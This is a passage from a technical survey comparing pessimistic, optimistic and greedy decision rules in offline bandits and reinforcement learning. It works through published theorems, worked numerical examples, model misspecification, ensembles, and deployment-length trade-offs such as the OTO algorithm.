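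The logarithmic factor can matter in small problems. In the example, the greedy agent's loss is exactly 0.085 in both cases. A pessimist with β = 2.716 picks B only if its four trials average more than about 1.86. If B is the better arm, this happens in about 2% of logs, so the pessimist loses about 0.37. The optimist loses the same amount if B is the worse arm. Worst-case loss is therefore no reason to prefer pessimism here, since the optimist's is the same and the greedy agent's is lower.

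### Which logs favor which rule

The three rules behave very differently on individual problems. Let Δ(i) be arm i's gap and r(i) half the width of its interval. Xiao and colleagues show that, apart from a small term δ, each rule's expected loss is at most the value in the table for every arm i, so the smallest of these values gives the tightest bound.

| Rule | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| Pessimist | Δ(i) + 2r(i) |
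| Optimist | Δ(i) + 2 × the largest r(j) among arms worse than i |
| Greedy | Δ(i) + r(i) + the largest r(j) among arms worse than i |

The pessimist needs plenty of data on one good arm. The optimist needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good arm, but not on the good arm itself. The greedy agent needs plenty of data on both the good arm and the worse ones.

Suppose a robot has ten good grips and ten poor ones. If its log contains many trials of a few good grips and hardly any of the others, a pessimistic algorithm picks a good grip, while an optimistic one picks a grip with little data, which may well be poor. If the log instead contains many trials of all ten poor grips and few trials of the good ones, the pessimistic algorithm picks a poor grip and the optimistic one picks a good grip.

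Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 arms, whose means ran from 1 downward in steps of 0.01, using 500 logs for each setting. Pessimism had the lowest average loss when 30% of the trials were of the best arm, and also when 30% were of the tenth-best arm, with the remaining trials spread evenly. Optimism had the lowest average loss when only one trial in 10,000 was of the best arm, and also when the ten best arms were all very rare. In the first of these cases, a log of 100,000 trials would have ten trials of the best arm and about 1,010 of every other arm. Choosing the second-best arm instead of the best loses only 0.01 in these problems.

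In experiments where a random half or quarter of the arms had 100 trials each and the others had far less data, optimism and pessimism each did best on half of the problems with two arms. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100%.

When some arms are well sampled and others hardly at all, the pessimist has an advantage because it can compare the well-sampled arms with each other, while the optimist chooses among arms with almost no data. If five of ten arms are well sampled, the best of those five has an average rank of 1.8 among all ten, where 1 is the best. An arm picked at random has an average rank of 5.5, and the optimist does only a little better.

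Xiao and colleagues also prove a general version, but it compares limits on the losses instead of the losses themselves. If m of the k arms have unlimited data and the others have one trial each, the pessimist's limit is lower than the optimist's unless the well-sampled arms are exactly the m worst. With ten arms and m = 5, the pessimist's limit is the lower one for at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. Comparing limits can exaggerate the advantage of pessimism. With m = 1, the comparison favors pessimism in nine cases out of ten, yet the pessimist takes the one well-sampled arm, however good or bad it is. The optimist takes the arm with the best single result among the other nine and does slightly better on average.

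Both the simulations and the theorem assume that every selection of well-sampled arms is equally likely, so an arm's quality does not affect how often it appears in the log. In practice, people usually prefer actions they expect to work, which makes pessimism more attractive. But a log may predate the best grips or come from a system that performed poorly. We cannot determine from the theory how common such logs are.

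### No rule is near-optimal on every problem

For online learning, Lai and Robbins found the best achievable rate of regret on each problem and a single algorithm that attains it on all of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do the same with fixed data. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest loss that any minimax-optimal algorithm has on it. They count an algorithm as minimax optimal if its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible.

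The proof uses two problems with different best arms. Suppose the log has 400 trials of A and 25 of B, again with noise of standard deviation 1. In one problem the true means are 0.53 for A and 0.03 for B, and in the other they are 0.47 and 0.97. A's mean is almost the same in both, so the agent has to rely mostly on the 25 trials of B to tell which problem it faces. The table shows how often each rule picks the wrong arm.

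| Rule | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.0005% | 33% |
| Greedy | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Optimist | 33% | 0.0005% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, implies that every rule errs in at least 0.8% of logs, the greedy agent's error rate, in at least one of the two problems. In that problem, either the pessimist or the optimist has an error rate about 1,400 times lower than 0.8%. As the log grows, Xiao and colleagues can find pairs of problems that make this ratio arbitrarily large.

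An online agent avoids this dilemma because it can try B a few more times and find out which problem it faces. With fixed data, the agent has to choose which of the two errors to risk.

However, the theorem compares ratios of losses, and the losses can be tiny. With 100 trials of each arm, the two problems in the original proof have a gap of 1, and the greedy agent's loss is less than one trillionth. The ratio is large only because another rule's loss is even smaller. All the rules in the family keep their minimax guarantee, so the theorem shows that no rule is universally best, but not that a sensible rule must lose much.

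### A criterion that favors pessimism

To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues adjust for each problem's difficulty by dividing the loss by the error one would expect in estimating the best arm's mean if one already knew which arm was best. This error is of order 1/√n\*, where n\* is the number of trials of the best arm. For a fixed number of arms, the pessimist's ratio is at most of order √(log N), where N is the total number of trials. The ratio has no such limit for the optimist or the greedy agent.

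Their counterexample has two arms with a gap of 0.1. The worse arm has a single trial, and the number of trials of the better arm grows. The table gives each agent's loss divided by 1/√n\*, with δ = 1/√N.

| Trials of the better arm | Pessimist | Greedy | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 46 | 100 |

The greedy agent keeps losing about 0.046 and the optimist about 0.1, however much data the better arm has.

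Now suppose the better arm has the single trial and the worse arm has a million. The pessimist almost always picks the worse arm and loses about 0.1. But the better arm's mean is very hard to estimate from one trial, so the criterion divides this loss by 1, and the ratio is only 0.1. The criterion therefore gives little weight to the problems on which pessimism does badly.

Another weighting would favor optimism. If we divided the loss by the largest 1/√n among the arms that are worse than the best, the optimist's ratio would never exceed a logarithmic factor, because of the limit in the earlier table. The pessimist's ratio in the reversed example would be 100. The weighted criterion therefore describes when pessimism works but does not by itself give a reason to be pessimistic. Xiao and colleagues accept this and write that their result "only provides a characterization of pessimism". They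 also mention older arguments, such as a 1989 theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler that derives worst-case choice from axioms about aversion to uncertainty, but these do not show that pessimism reduces regret.

There is a reason to prefer pessimism if we have grounds to care most about problems in which the logged data cover the best arm well, for example because we believe that whoever produced the log usually chose well.

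Sentenac and colleagues point to another advantage of pessimism, which does not depend on where the best arm is. They compare the pessimistic agent with the logging policy, which picks each arm as often as the log did. The pessimist's inequality implies that the agent's choice is at most 2r(i) worse than any arm i. Averaged over the log, this means the choice is at most 2β√(k/N) worse than the logging policy, for k arms and N trials. With ten arms, a million trials and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.02. An optimist has no such guarantee, because it may pick a poor arm that the log contains only once. Someone replacing a system that already works may care more about this comparison than about the loss against an unknown best arm.

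### Fixing the quality of the log

Other theorems do single out pessimism by a minimax criterion. According to Sentenac and colleagues, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) took the worst case only over problems with a given coverage coefficient C, which in a bandit is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the logged data. They found that pessimism is minimax optimal for every C in contextual bandits and MDPs, and for a wide range of C in ordinary bandits. They call pessimism adaptively optimal because achieving this doesn't require knowing C.

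The exception is an ordinary bandit in which the logging policy picks the best arm more than half the time. A rule that ignores the rewards and picks the most-played arm then does better. Suppose there are two arms and the logging policy picks the better one with probability 0.6. The better arm is played in half the trials or fewer in about 3% of logs with 100 trials, but in only about one in 10 billion logs with 1,000.

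These results differ from those of Xiao and colleagues without contradicting them, because the two groups take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each arm, so their set includes problems in which the best arm has the least data. In a log of 10,000 trials with only four of B, C is 2,500 if B is the best arm. Limiting C to 10 excludes that problem and all others in which the best arm is rare. In the remaining problems, the pessimist always has a well-sampled good arm to choose, but a single lucky trial of a poor arm can still mislead the greedy agent.

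An agent that knew C was at most 10 could discard every arm that made up much less than a tenth of the log. Pessimism has a similar effect without requiring the agent to know C.

Chen and colleagues prove a sharp version for discounted MDPs. Their pessimistic algorithm, VI-LCB, comes within ε of the best policy's value with about

SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and ε is the allowed loss, not the approximation error. They also prove that no algorithm can need substantially fewer in the worst case for a given C. Unlike some earlier results, theirs holds for any ε up to the largest possible value, so it applies even to small datasets.

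Suppose there are 1,000 states and 100 actions, with γ = 0.9, C = 2 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10. The formula gives 2 million samples, although the MDP has 100 million transition probabilities. An agent that could sample any state and action from a simulator but had no log would need about 100 million samples by the corresponding formula. A log that covers the best policy well therefore reduces the requirement by a factor of 50, because the agent can concentrate on the states and actions that appear often in the log.

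This strongly supports pessimism when the log covers a good policy, but optimism can still apply to fixed data. If a log shows convincingly that 90 of 100 arms are poor and contains little data on the other ten, one of those ten may be the best choice even without further exploration. The theorems for a given C do not contradict this. When the best arm is rare in the log, C is very large, and the theorems show only that no algorithm can guarantee a small loss.

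### An agent with a trusted prior

A Bayesian agent's expected regret is the expected value of the best arm minus the expected reward of the arm it picks, both under its posterior. Its choice doesn't affect the first quantity, so the agent minimizes expected regret by picking the arm with the highest posterior mean, with no penalty for uncertainty.

The selection effect is not a problem for this agent if its prior is right. The earlier log had four trials of each of 100 poor arms (true mean 0) and 400 trials of a good one (true mean 1), and the greedy agent picked a poor arm about nine times out of ten. If a Bayesian agent expects the arms' true means to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it moves an arm's average halfway toward 0 after four trials, so the highest average among the poor arms typically falls from 1.25 to 0.63. The good arm's average barely changes,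 from 1 to 0.99, and the agent picks the good arm in more than 99% of such logs.

This agent's apparent caution comes entirely from its prior. If it had expected true means around 2, it would have raised its estimates for the poor arms to about 1 on average, with the highest near 1.63. It would then almost always have picked a poor arm, much as an optimist would.

### Reward, regret and confidence

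*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) takes the case against pessimism further. Its agent is itself averse to risk, because it minimizes an upper bound on its regret that holds with probability 1 − δ under the posterior, rather than its expected regret. The paper shows that maximizing a lower confidence bound can be the wrong choice even for this agent.

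Suppose an agent knows that one arm has a mean of 0.50. Nine other arms have independent normal posteriors, each with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the lower bound for each uncertain arm is 1.28 standard deviations below its posterior mean, or 0.492. This is less than 0.50, so a pessimistic agent picks the known arm.

| Choice | Expected reward | Reward it reaches with 90% probability | Expected regret | Regret it stays below with 90% probability |
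|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One uncertain arm | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random uncertain arm each round | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

A pessimist that picks the known arm is certain to get 0.50, but one of the other nine arms is very likely to be much better, so its regret is almost certain to be large. Compared with picking a single uncertain arm, this choice raises its 90% reward by less than 0.01 and lowers its expected reward by 0.12.

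For a normal posterior, maximizing a lower bound is optimal if the agent must always use the same arm and wants the highest reward it can count on with a given probability. Choosing an arm at random in every round does better in the example, because the agent's average reward then depends on all nine arms, whose uncertainties partly cancel. This benefit requires many rounds. An agent that chooses at random once and keeps that arm has the same risk as in the second row.

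Petrik and colleagues prove a general result for examples like this, with one known arm and several equally good uncertain ones. With ten arms and δ = 0.1, their bounds guarantee that pessimism has higher regret once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations. The exact calculation in the table shows that pessimism can have higher regret even with a smaller penalty.

Their own algorithm, BRMOB, chooses a probability for each arm. Given a set of probabilities, it takes the difference between each arm's reward and the average reward those probabilities would give, then adds the posterior mean of that difference to a multiple of its standard deviation. It picks the probabilities that minimize the largest of these sums. Optional steps tighten the resulting limit on regret by dividing the allowed error unevenly among the arms.

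Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB with three other methods on synthetic problems, averaging over 100 runs. Some problems had 5 or 50 arms with a separate feature for each, and others had 10, 50 or 100 arms with four random features. BRMOB had lower regret than the others overall, especially when the posterior was still wide, though it did less well when there were many more arms than features. Picking the arm with the highest posterior mean also clearly beat FlatOPO, a pessimistic algorithm from 2023.

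FlatOPO, however, is extremely pessimistic. Its penalty is √(5d log(1/δ)) standard deviations for d features, which is 24 for d = 50 and δ = 0.1. BRMOB's penalty in the same problem is about 2.9 standard deviations. Petrik and colleagues report that they tried other penalties and that FlatOPO did not do better than the highest posterior mean with any of them. This makes the result more convincing than the comparison with the original penalty alone.

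The experiments also measured regret by sampling from the same posterior that the agents used to choose their actions, so they show which rule is best if the posterior is right, but not how much an agent loses if it is wrong. Even a seemingly neutral prior can hurt performance. With a flat prior, which treats all possible means as equally likely, the posterior mean is the sample mean, so the Bayesian agent would do no better than the greedy one in the log with 100 poor arms.

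## How pessimism fails when the model class is wrong

Pessimism protects an agent only if its lower bound on the chosen action's value is below the true value. Suppose an action's true mean reward is 0.5, but a wrong model estimates it at 0.7. With β = 2.716 and 100 observations, the agent's lower bound is 0.428, which is valid. From the 185th observation on, the bound is above 0.5, and more data only move it closer to 0.7. With 10,000 observations, the agent subtracts only 0.027, so the bound is 0.673.

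### A setting the robot has never tried

Suppose three pressure settings, x = −1, 0 and 1, have mean rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, and the robot models the mean reward as a straight line in x. It has logged 5,000 trials of each outer setting and none of the middle one. The fitted line is nearly flat at 0.7, so it predicts about 0.7 for the middle setting. A fitted line is most precise at the center of its data, so the middle setting has the narrowest confidence interval of the three.

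| Setting | True mean | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.662 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.673 |

The pessimist picks the middle setting and loses 0.2 per round. Noise tilts the line slightly, and a large enough tilt puts one of the outer settings ahead. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the pessimist still picks the middle setting in about 74% of logs, regardless of their size. Doubling β raises that share to 98%. Greedy and optimistic agents pick an outer setting and lose nothing.

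Optimistic algorithms can allow for a wrong model by widening their intervals. Here the best line is flat at 0.6, so ε = 0.1, and the widened lower bounds are 0.473 for the middle setting and 0.420 for the outer ones. The middle bound is now valid, but the extra penalty is larger for the outer settings, so the robot picks the middle in almost every log. The pessimist's guarantee holds again, but it only limits the loss to 0.56.

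In general, let b be the largest error that remains in the estimates however much data the agent has. With unwidened intervals, the pessimist's inequality becomes

μ(a\*) ≤ μ(a) + 2r(a\*) + 2b.

The agent may underrate the best action by up to b and overrate the chosen one by up to b. Good data on the best action shrink r(a\*) but not b. The bound b must hold for every action, because we don't know in advance which one the agent will choose.

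### How coverage multiplies the error

In an MDP, a small error at each step can add up to a large error in a policy's value. The Bellman error of a value function f compares two numbers: the value f gives to a state and action, and the expected reward plus γ times the value f gives to the next state. A policy's true value function has a Bellman error of zero everywhere. For any other f, Jiang and Xie show that

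estimated value − true value = (average Bellman error where the policy goes) / (1 − γ).

The agent can measure errors only where it has data. With C as the coverage coefficient, now for the policy being evaluated, the average squared error where the policy goes is at most C times the average squared error on the log. The value estimate is therefore off by at most

√C × (root-mean-square Bellman error on the log) / (1 − γ).

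Suppose γ = 0.9, damp boxes make up 1% of a warehouse log, and f has a Bellman error of 0.2 on damp boxes and zero elsewhere. The root-mean-square error on the log is only 0.02. But a policy that handles only damp boxes has C = 100 and an error of 0.2 at every step, so f overstates its value by 2, out of a possible 10. The formula also gives 2, from √100 × 0.02 / 0.1. For a policy with C = 4, the same error on the log could change the value by at most 0.4.

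If the model class is correct, the model's error on the logged data shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged transitions. If the class is wrong, there is also an approximation error that does not shrink as n grows. A factor of √C/(1 − γ) multiplies both errors. Penalties for scarce data help while the log is small. But if the log has ten million transitions and 1% of them involve damp boxes, those 100,000 transitions are enough to make the penalty on damp boxes negligible, even though the approximation error remains.

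Positive and negative errors along a policy's path can cancel, so most policies will do better than this limit. But an agent that searches for the policy with the highest bound tends to find one whose errors are mostly positive.

### When the true value function is missing

Jiang and Xie analyze a method that judges each policy by its lowest plausible value function, using two assumptions about the class of value functions. The first is that the class contains the true value function of every policy considered, which ensures that the lowest value is never above the true one. The second is completeness for the comparison policy, which keeps that policy's lower bound from being far too low.

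If the class lacks the true value function of a bad policy, the lowest value among the remaining candidates may be too high, and the agent may choose that policy, even if it is the only such policy among a million. If completeness fails for a good policy, its lower bound may be too low, and the agent may pass it over. Maximizing the worst-case improvement over a reference policy can also fail, because a harmful change may look like an improvement under every remaining candidate if all of them are wrong.

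Completeness matters because the agent cannot observe the Bellman error directly. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a good state, where the robot earns 1, or a bad state, where it earns 0, and there is no discounting. The correct value of the move is 0.5. This always differs by 0.5 from the value of the next state, so the average squared error is 0.25 even though the Bellman error is zero. A second function also values the move at 0.5, but values the good state at 0.75 and the bad one at 0.25. Its average squared error is 0.0625 for the move and 0.0625 for the final rewards, or 0.125 in total. Ordinary least squares therefore selects the wrong function, even with unlimited data.

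The usual correction subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in a helper class achieves on the same targets. This removes the noise if the helper class contains the average target. Otherwise the agent subtracts too much, and an inconsistent value function can look consistent.

### Checking a policy with the same log

Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, recommend evaluating a learned policy on logged data before using it. But an evaluation that relies on the same wrong model class can repeat the error that made the policy look good.

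Choosing between two value functions offline is difficult even when one of them is exactly right. Jiang and Xie point out that the standard methods cannot do it without a suitable helper class. BVFT (2021) builds a helper class from the two candidates by rounding their predictions and grouping state-action pairs that receive the same two rounded numbers. If values run from 0 to 10 and are rounded to the nearest 0.5, there are about 400 groups, however many states there are. BVFT then checks which candidate is consistent with the averages over these groups. Its guarantee still requires one candidate to be nearly correct, and it needs a more complicated kind of coverage.

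Importance sampling needs no value function. It weights each logged episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the logging policy. A lower bound computed this way does not depend on the model class, provided the logging probabilities are known. But the weights can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the new policy raises no action's probability by more than 5%, the largest possible weight over 20 steps is only 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Importance sampling can therefore check small changes to a long-running policy, but rarely large ones.

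Some limits apply to every algorithm. Jiang and Xie report a 2021 proof that estimating a single policy's value can take an impractical amount of data, even if the log covers the policy well and the class contains its exact value function. Che lists a similar result where the class contains every policy's value function and the log covers every direction in feature space. In ordinary regression, the corresponding assumptions are sufficient. These limits apply to algorithms designed for wrong classes because they must also handle exact ones. The hidden-action construction also applies in a bandit with very many actions, because a fixed log helps no more than tests the agent could choose for itself.

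### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Many agents train several models and use their disagreement as the penalty. Each model's prediction is the true value, plus an error that all the models share, plus a deviation of its own. Disagreement measures only the individual deviations.

Suppose the robot with three pressure settings fits 100 straight lines, each to a random resample of its log. At the middle setting, the predictions are all about 0.2 too high, but their standard deviation is only about 0.01. The standard deviation is about 0.014 at the outer settings, where the predictions are right on average. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation is therefore smallest at the middle setting, where the error is largest. Even if the robot subtracted ten standard deviations, it would value the middle setting at about 0.6, which is above that setting's true mean of 0.5 and the 0.56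 it would give the outer settings.

More flexible models might reveal the problem. A quadratic curve has three weights, and data from two settings cannot determine all of them. Quadratic models trained from different random starting weights would fit the outer settings equally well but disagree about the middle. Disagreement can therefore show where data is missing if the model class allows different predictions there.

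Using more flexible models does not help if the logged data biases them all in the same way. In the earlier example, workers used the hard grip only on dry-looking boxes, so all the models would overestimate how well that grip works on ordinary boxes, and more data would bring their estimates closer together.

The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL assume that uncertainty is high wherever the learned model is inaccurate, and these examples violate that assumption. Finding out how often ensembles of neural networks violate it requires checking whether each penalty is at least as large as the model's error. A good benchmark score is not enough, because it measures only the reward a policy earned.

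### Caution that never meets contrary evidence

Pessimism can also fail when the agent is free to collect data. Suppose the agent knows that a safe action earns 0.5 per round, and its candidate models predict that a risky action earns either 0.2 or 0.6. The pessimist compares 0.5 with 0.2 and takes the safe action. The safe action's rewards contain no information about the risky one, so the pessimist keeps taking the safe action. If the risky action actually earns 0.9, the pessimist earns 0.4 less than it could in every round.

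The pessimist would also choose the safe action if the risky action earned 0.6, so this failure doesn't require a wrong model class. But if one of the candidates were true, the pessimist would know that it could lose at most 0.1 per round, whereas with a wrong class it cannot tell how much it might be losing.

The optimist compares 0.6 with 0.5 and tries the risky action. If the noise is normally distributed, the optimist's data favor 0.6 over 0.2 whenever the true mean is above 0.4. The table gives each agent's long-run loss per round, ignoring the small chance that early bad luck misleads the optimist.

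| True mean of the risky action | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0, after some early losses |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the true mean is 0.9, the optimist's model is still wrong by 0.3, but this does no harm because it leads to the right action. If the true mean is 0.45, the optimist keeps choosing the risky action forever and loses 0.05 per round.

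The optimist's losses are small here only because of the particular candidates. If they were −2 and 0.6 and the true mean were −0.6, the data would still favor 0.6, and the optimist would lose 1.1 per round forever. The optimist could at least discover this from its data on the risky action's rewards, while the pessimist has no such data. Even with a true mean of 0.45 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the average of those rewards would be about two standard errors below 0.5 after 1,600 trials.

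A pessimist that minimizes worst-case regret would avoid this failure. Jiang and Xie note that this criterion can lead to different choices from maximizing worst-case reward. With candidate means of 0.2 and 0.6, the regret minimizer takes the risky action at random in a quarter of rounds. Its expected regret is then 0.075 per round under either candidate, compared with a worst case of 0.1 for always playing safe. The random choices also produce data, so if the true mean is 0.9, the agent soon rules out 0.2 and switches to the risky action.

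### Investors who can switch models

So far the agent has been unable to consider models outside its original candidates. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) examines which wrong models survive when an agent can replace them. The agent acts on one model while comparing it with a competing model. It switches when the results so far are more probable under the competing model by a ratio above a fixed threshold, and it can switch back later.

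In one application, an investor chooses one asset per period. A safe asset pays a known return. Each risky asset's average return depends on a market factor common to all the assets and a factor of its own, and its actual returns are normally distributed around that average. The investor is certain of a value for the market factor that is usually wrong, and learns only about the assets' own factors.

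Ba assumes that at least one risky asset truly beats the safe one, although no risky asset could do so in the worst possible market and every one would in the best.

Suppose the two factors add up. The market factor can be anything from 0% to 10% and is actually 5%. An asset's own factor lies between −2% and 2%, and the best asset's is 1%, so that asset returns 6% on average. The safe asset pays 4%.

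| Investor's belief about the market factor | Consequence | Can the model persist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | expects at most 3% from any risky asset and never buys one | yes |
| 4.5% | can explain the best asset's 6% with an own factor of 1.5% | yes |
| 7% | can explain the best asset's 6% with an own factor of −1% | yes |
| 9% | expects at least 7% from every risky asset | no |

Extreme pessimism (a belief below 2%) persists because it keeps the investor out of the market. The safe asset's return is the same under every reasonable model, so the correct model fits the investor's data no better than the pessimistic one, and the ratio of their fits never reaches the threshold for switching. Extreme optimism (a belief above 8%) keeps the investor in the market, where returns are lower than the optimistic model can explain. A less optimistic model fits these returns better and eventually replaces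 it.

Discovering that a model is wrong can take a long time. If returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the threshold is 20, an investor who expects a 7% return needs about 1,350 periods on average to switch to a model that correctly predicts 6%.

Mild biases in both directions can also persist against any competing model, including the correct one, though only with positive probability and for some starting beliefs. A mild optimist who believes the market factor is 7% can predict the best asset's return exactly by underrating the asset itself, and loses nothing by holding it. But a mild pessimist who believes the market factor is 4.5% and every asset's own factor is below −0.5% stays with the safe asset and loses 2 percentage points per period. Ba shows that a model can persist against every competitor only if the agent's starting beliefs are firmly concentrated near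 ones that its own data will confirm. According to a later version of the work, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a simple wrong model with such entrenched beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one.

The asymmetry between the extremes is in which errors the investor discovers, and it doesn't show which errors cost more. Extreme pessimism is costly in this application because the application assumes that some risky asset beats the safe one. If none did, the extreme pessimist would lose nothing, while the optimist would lose money in every period until it changed its model. A single ruinous investment could also cost more than many years of missed gains.

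With several competing models, even an agent that starts with the true model can become needlessly cautious. Ba gives an example that, with a switching threshold of 4, amounts to rolling a fair die repeatedly. Rolling a 1 costs the agent 6 units, and it can pay a small fee per roll for protection that has no effect. Each of six competing models favors a different number, predicting that it will come up at least 78% of the time without protection. Whatever the first roll, one of these models makes it more than four times as probable as the true model does, so the agent switches to that model. All six models exaggerate the chance of rolling a 1 without protection, so the agent now pays the fee. With protection, every model predicts the same fair die, so no later roll can change the agent's mind. If the threshold is higher than the number of competing models, this kind of early mistake no longer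 determines which models can persist.

In another of Ba's applications, the optimistic bias persists more easily. A worker misjudges their own ability and learns about a teammate's ability from their joint output. An overconfident worker blames disappointing output on the teammate and works less, because effort adds less output with a weak teammate. This makes the teammate look even weaker. The worker's effort can then settle at a level where the wrong model predicts output exactly, so overconfidence of any degree can persist. An underconfident worker overrates the teammate and works harder, but the extra effort makes the teammate look less able, and the worker cuts back again. Depending on the size of the bias, effort may keep moving between two levels. No single value for the teammate's ability explains the output at both levels, so a competing model with a more accurate estimate of the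 worker's own ability fits better and replaces the original.

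## How the length of deployment changes the choice

A deployed agent often starts with a log and then observes the results of its own actions, so it can correct some of its errors if it runs for long enough. Whether an uncertain action is worth trying therefore depends on how many rounds remain.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose arm A has a mean of 0.6, and arm B's mean is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.5. If B is the worse arm, an optimist with β = 2.716 tries it up to 129 more times before going back to A, and each trial loses 0.1. If B is the better arm, the agent gains 0.3 in every round. Over T rounds, the expected gain from trying B is

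0.1 × 0.3 × T − 0.9 × 0.1 × 129 = 0.03T − 11.61,

which is positive only if T is above 387. If the chance that B is the better arm is 1% instead of 10%, the break-even point rises to about 4,260 rounds. If it is above 25%, B's expected reward is higher than A's, and trying it pays at any length.

The calculation assumes that the agent always needs the same number of trials and never returns to B after dropping it. In practice, an optimistic agent occasionally returns, which raises the break-even point to about 550 rounds. With the wider intervals that hold at every round (β about 6.5), the break-even point is about 690 rounds even without those returns. Discounting can remove the break-even point. For example, if each round's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 6.5, even if the deployment never ends. The calculation also assumes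 that a bad trial does no lasting damage and that someone can say how likely B is to be good, which four logged trials are not enough to settle.

### Guarantees for short and long deployments

Sentenac and colleagues compare optimism and pessimism without assigning a probability to B. They measure each agent's regret against the best arm and against the logging policy. The table shows the average losses per round, ignoring constants and logarithms, that their worst-case rates imply for a log of 10,000 trials of ten arms. One arm has four trials, and the others share the rest equally.

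| Rounds | Pessimist, against best arm | Optimist, against best arm | Pessimist, against logging policy | Optimist, against logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

In a single round, as with fixed data, the two agents differ only in their guarantees relative to the logging policy. The optimist's guarantee catches up with the pessimist's after about 11,000 rounds, slightly more than the number of trials in the log. The pessimist's loss relative to the best arm may never fall, because the pessimist may never try that arm.

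If the log contains the same number of trials of every arm, these guarantees give pessimism no advantage, even in a deployment of one round.

### An exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues' own algorithm, OTO (for "offline-to-online"), explores only as far as a budget allows. Let c be the most that the pessimist can lose per round against the logging policy, according to its guarantee. For K arms and a log with mᵢ trials of arm i and m trials in total,

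c = √(2 log(K/δ)) × Σ√mᵢ / m.

A parameter α, unrelated to the α in earlier sections, sets how much extra loss the agent accepts. OTO works as follows:

1. Before the first round, find the highest lower confidence bound and subtract αc. The result is a fixed benchmark.
2. In each round, find the arm with the highest upper bound.
3. For every earlier round in which the agent played optimistically, take the current lower bound of the arm it played, minus the benchmark. Do the same for the arm it would now like to try, and add up the results.
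4. Add αc for every earlier pessimistic round and for every round still to come after this one.
5. If the total is positive, play the arm with the highest upper bound. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest lower bound.

In the earlier log, A averages 0.60 over 400 trials and B averages 0.75 over four. With β = 2.716 and α = 0.2, c is 0.148 and the benchmark is 0.435. B's lower bound is −0.608, so the first trial of B uses 1.04 of the budget, while each future round adds only 0.03. The agent therefore never tries B in a deployment of 36 rounds or fewer.

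In a deployment of 387 rounds, the agent's budget allows about two dozen trials of B if B's true mean is 0.5. The agent then returns to A, having lost about 2.4 units, compared with the optimist's 12.9. It would need a deployment of roughly 850 rounds to make all 129 trials. If B's mean is 0.9, its lower bound soon rises above the benchmark and starts adding to the budget, so a deployment of about 120 rounds is enough for the agent to stay with B.

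OTO explores at the start, when the agent has the most time left to use what it learns, and falls back on pessimism if the results are poor. If the agent doesn't know how long it will run, it first assumes two rounds and doubles its guess each time it runs longer than that. Each doubling can start another short period of exploration.

With high probability, OTO's regret against the logging policy after T rounds is at most (1 + α)cT, or (1 + 2α)cT if T is unknown. Sentenac and colleagues also state the first bound for every earlier round, but their proof covers only the end of the deployment. The bound can fail before then because an agent that expects a long deployment may start by pulling a very poor arm.

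OTO's regret bound against the best arm is similar to UCB's, plus a term of order K log(K/δ)/(αc). A small α protects the agent from doing much worse than the logging policy but makes this term larger. With the theorem's constant, the term is about 3,000 units for A and B. If the arms differ by 0.3, the bound is uninformative for deployments shorter than about 10,000 rounds, although OTO may do much better than the bound.

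### Simulated arms and real advertisements

Sentenac and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20 arms with a log of 2,000 trials, which had 200 trials for each of the first ten arms and none for the others. In one problem, the logged arms had a mean reward of 0.5 and the others 0.25. Pessimism had the lowest regret over both 200 and 2,000 rounds.

In the other problem, one of the unlogged arms had a mean of 0.75. The pessimist never tried it and lost 0.25 per round, but it still did better than the optimist over 200 rounds, because the optimist explored poor arms in most of them. Over 2,000 rounds, the optimist did much better. When OTO was given the length of the deployment, it switched to pessimism in every case except this problem over 2,000 rounds. Without the length, it also ended up behaving like the optimist in that case, but with higher regret.

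A second experiment used records of mobile advertisements from the company Avazu. Each arm was a model that predicts clicks and shows the advertisement it rates highest out of ten. The researchers first ran one model to log 30,000 choices, then trained six new models on that log.

The new models all looked better than the old one on held-out data from the log, where the best had a prediction loss of 0.566, compared with 0.666 for the old model. On a representative sample of advertisements, that same new model did worse than the old one, with a loss of 0.640 compared with 0.394. The log contained only advertisements the old model had chosen, so it was a poor guide to how a new model would do when choosing from the full range.

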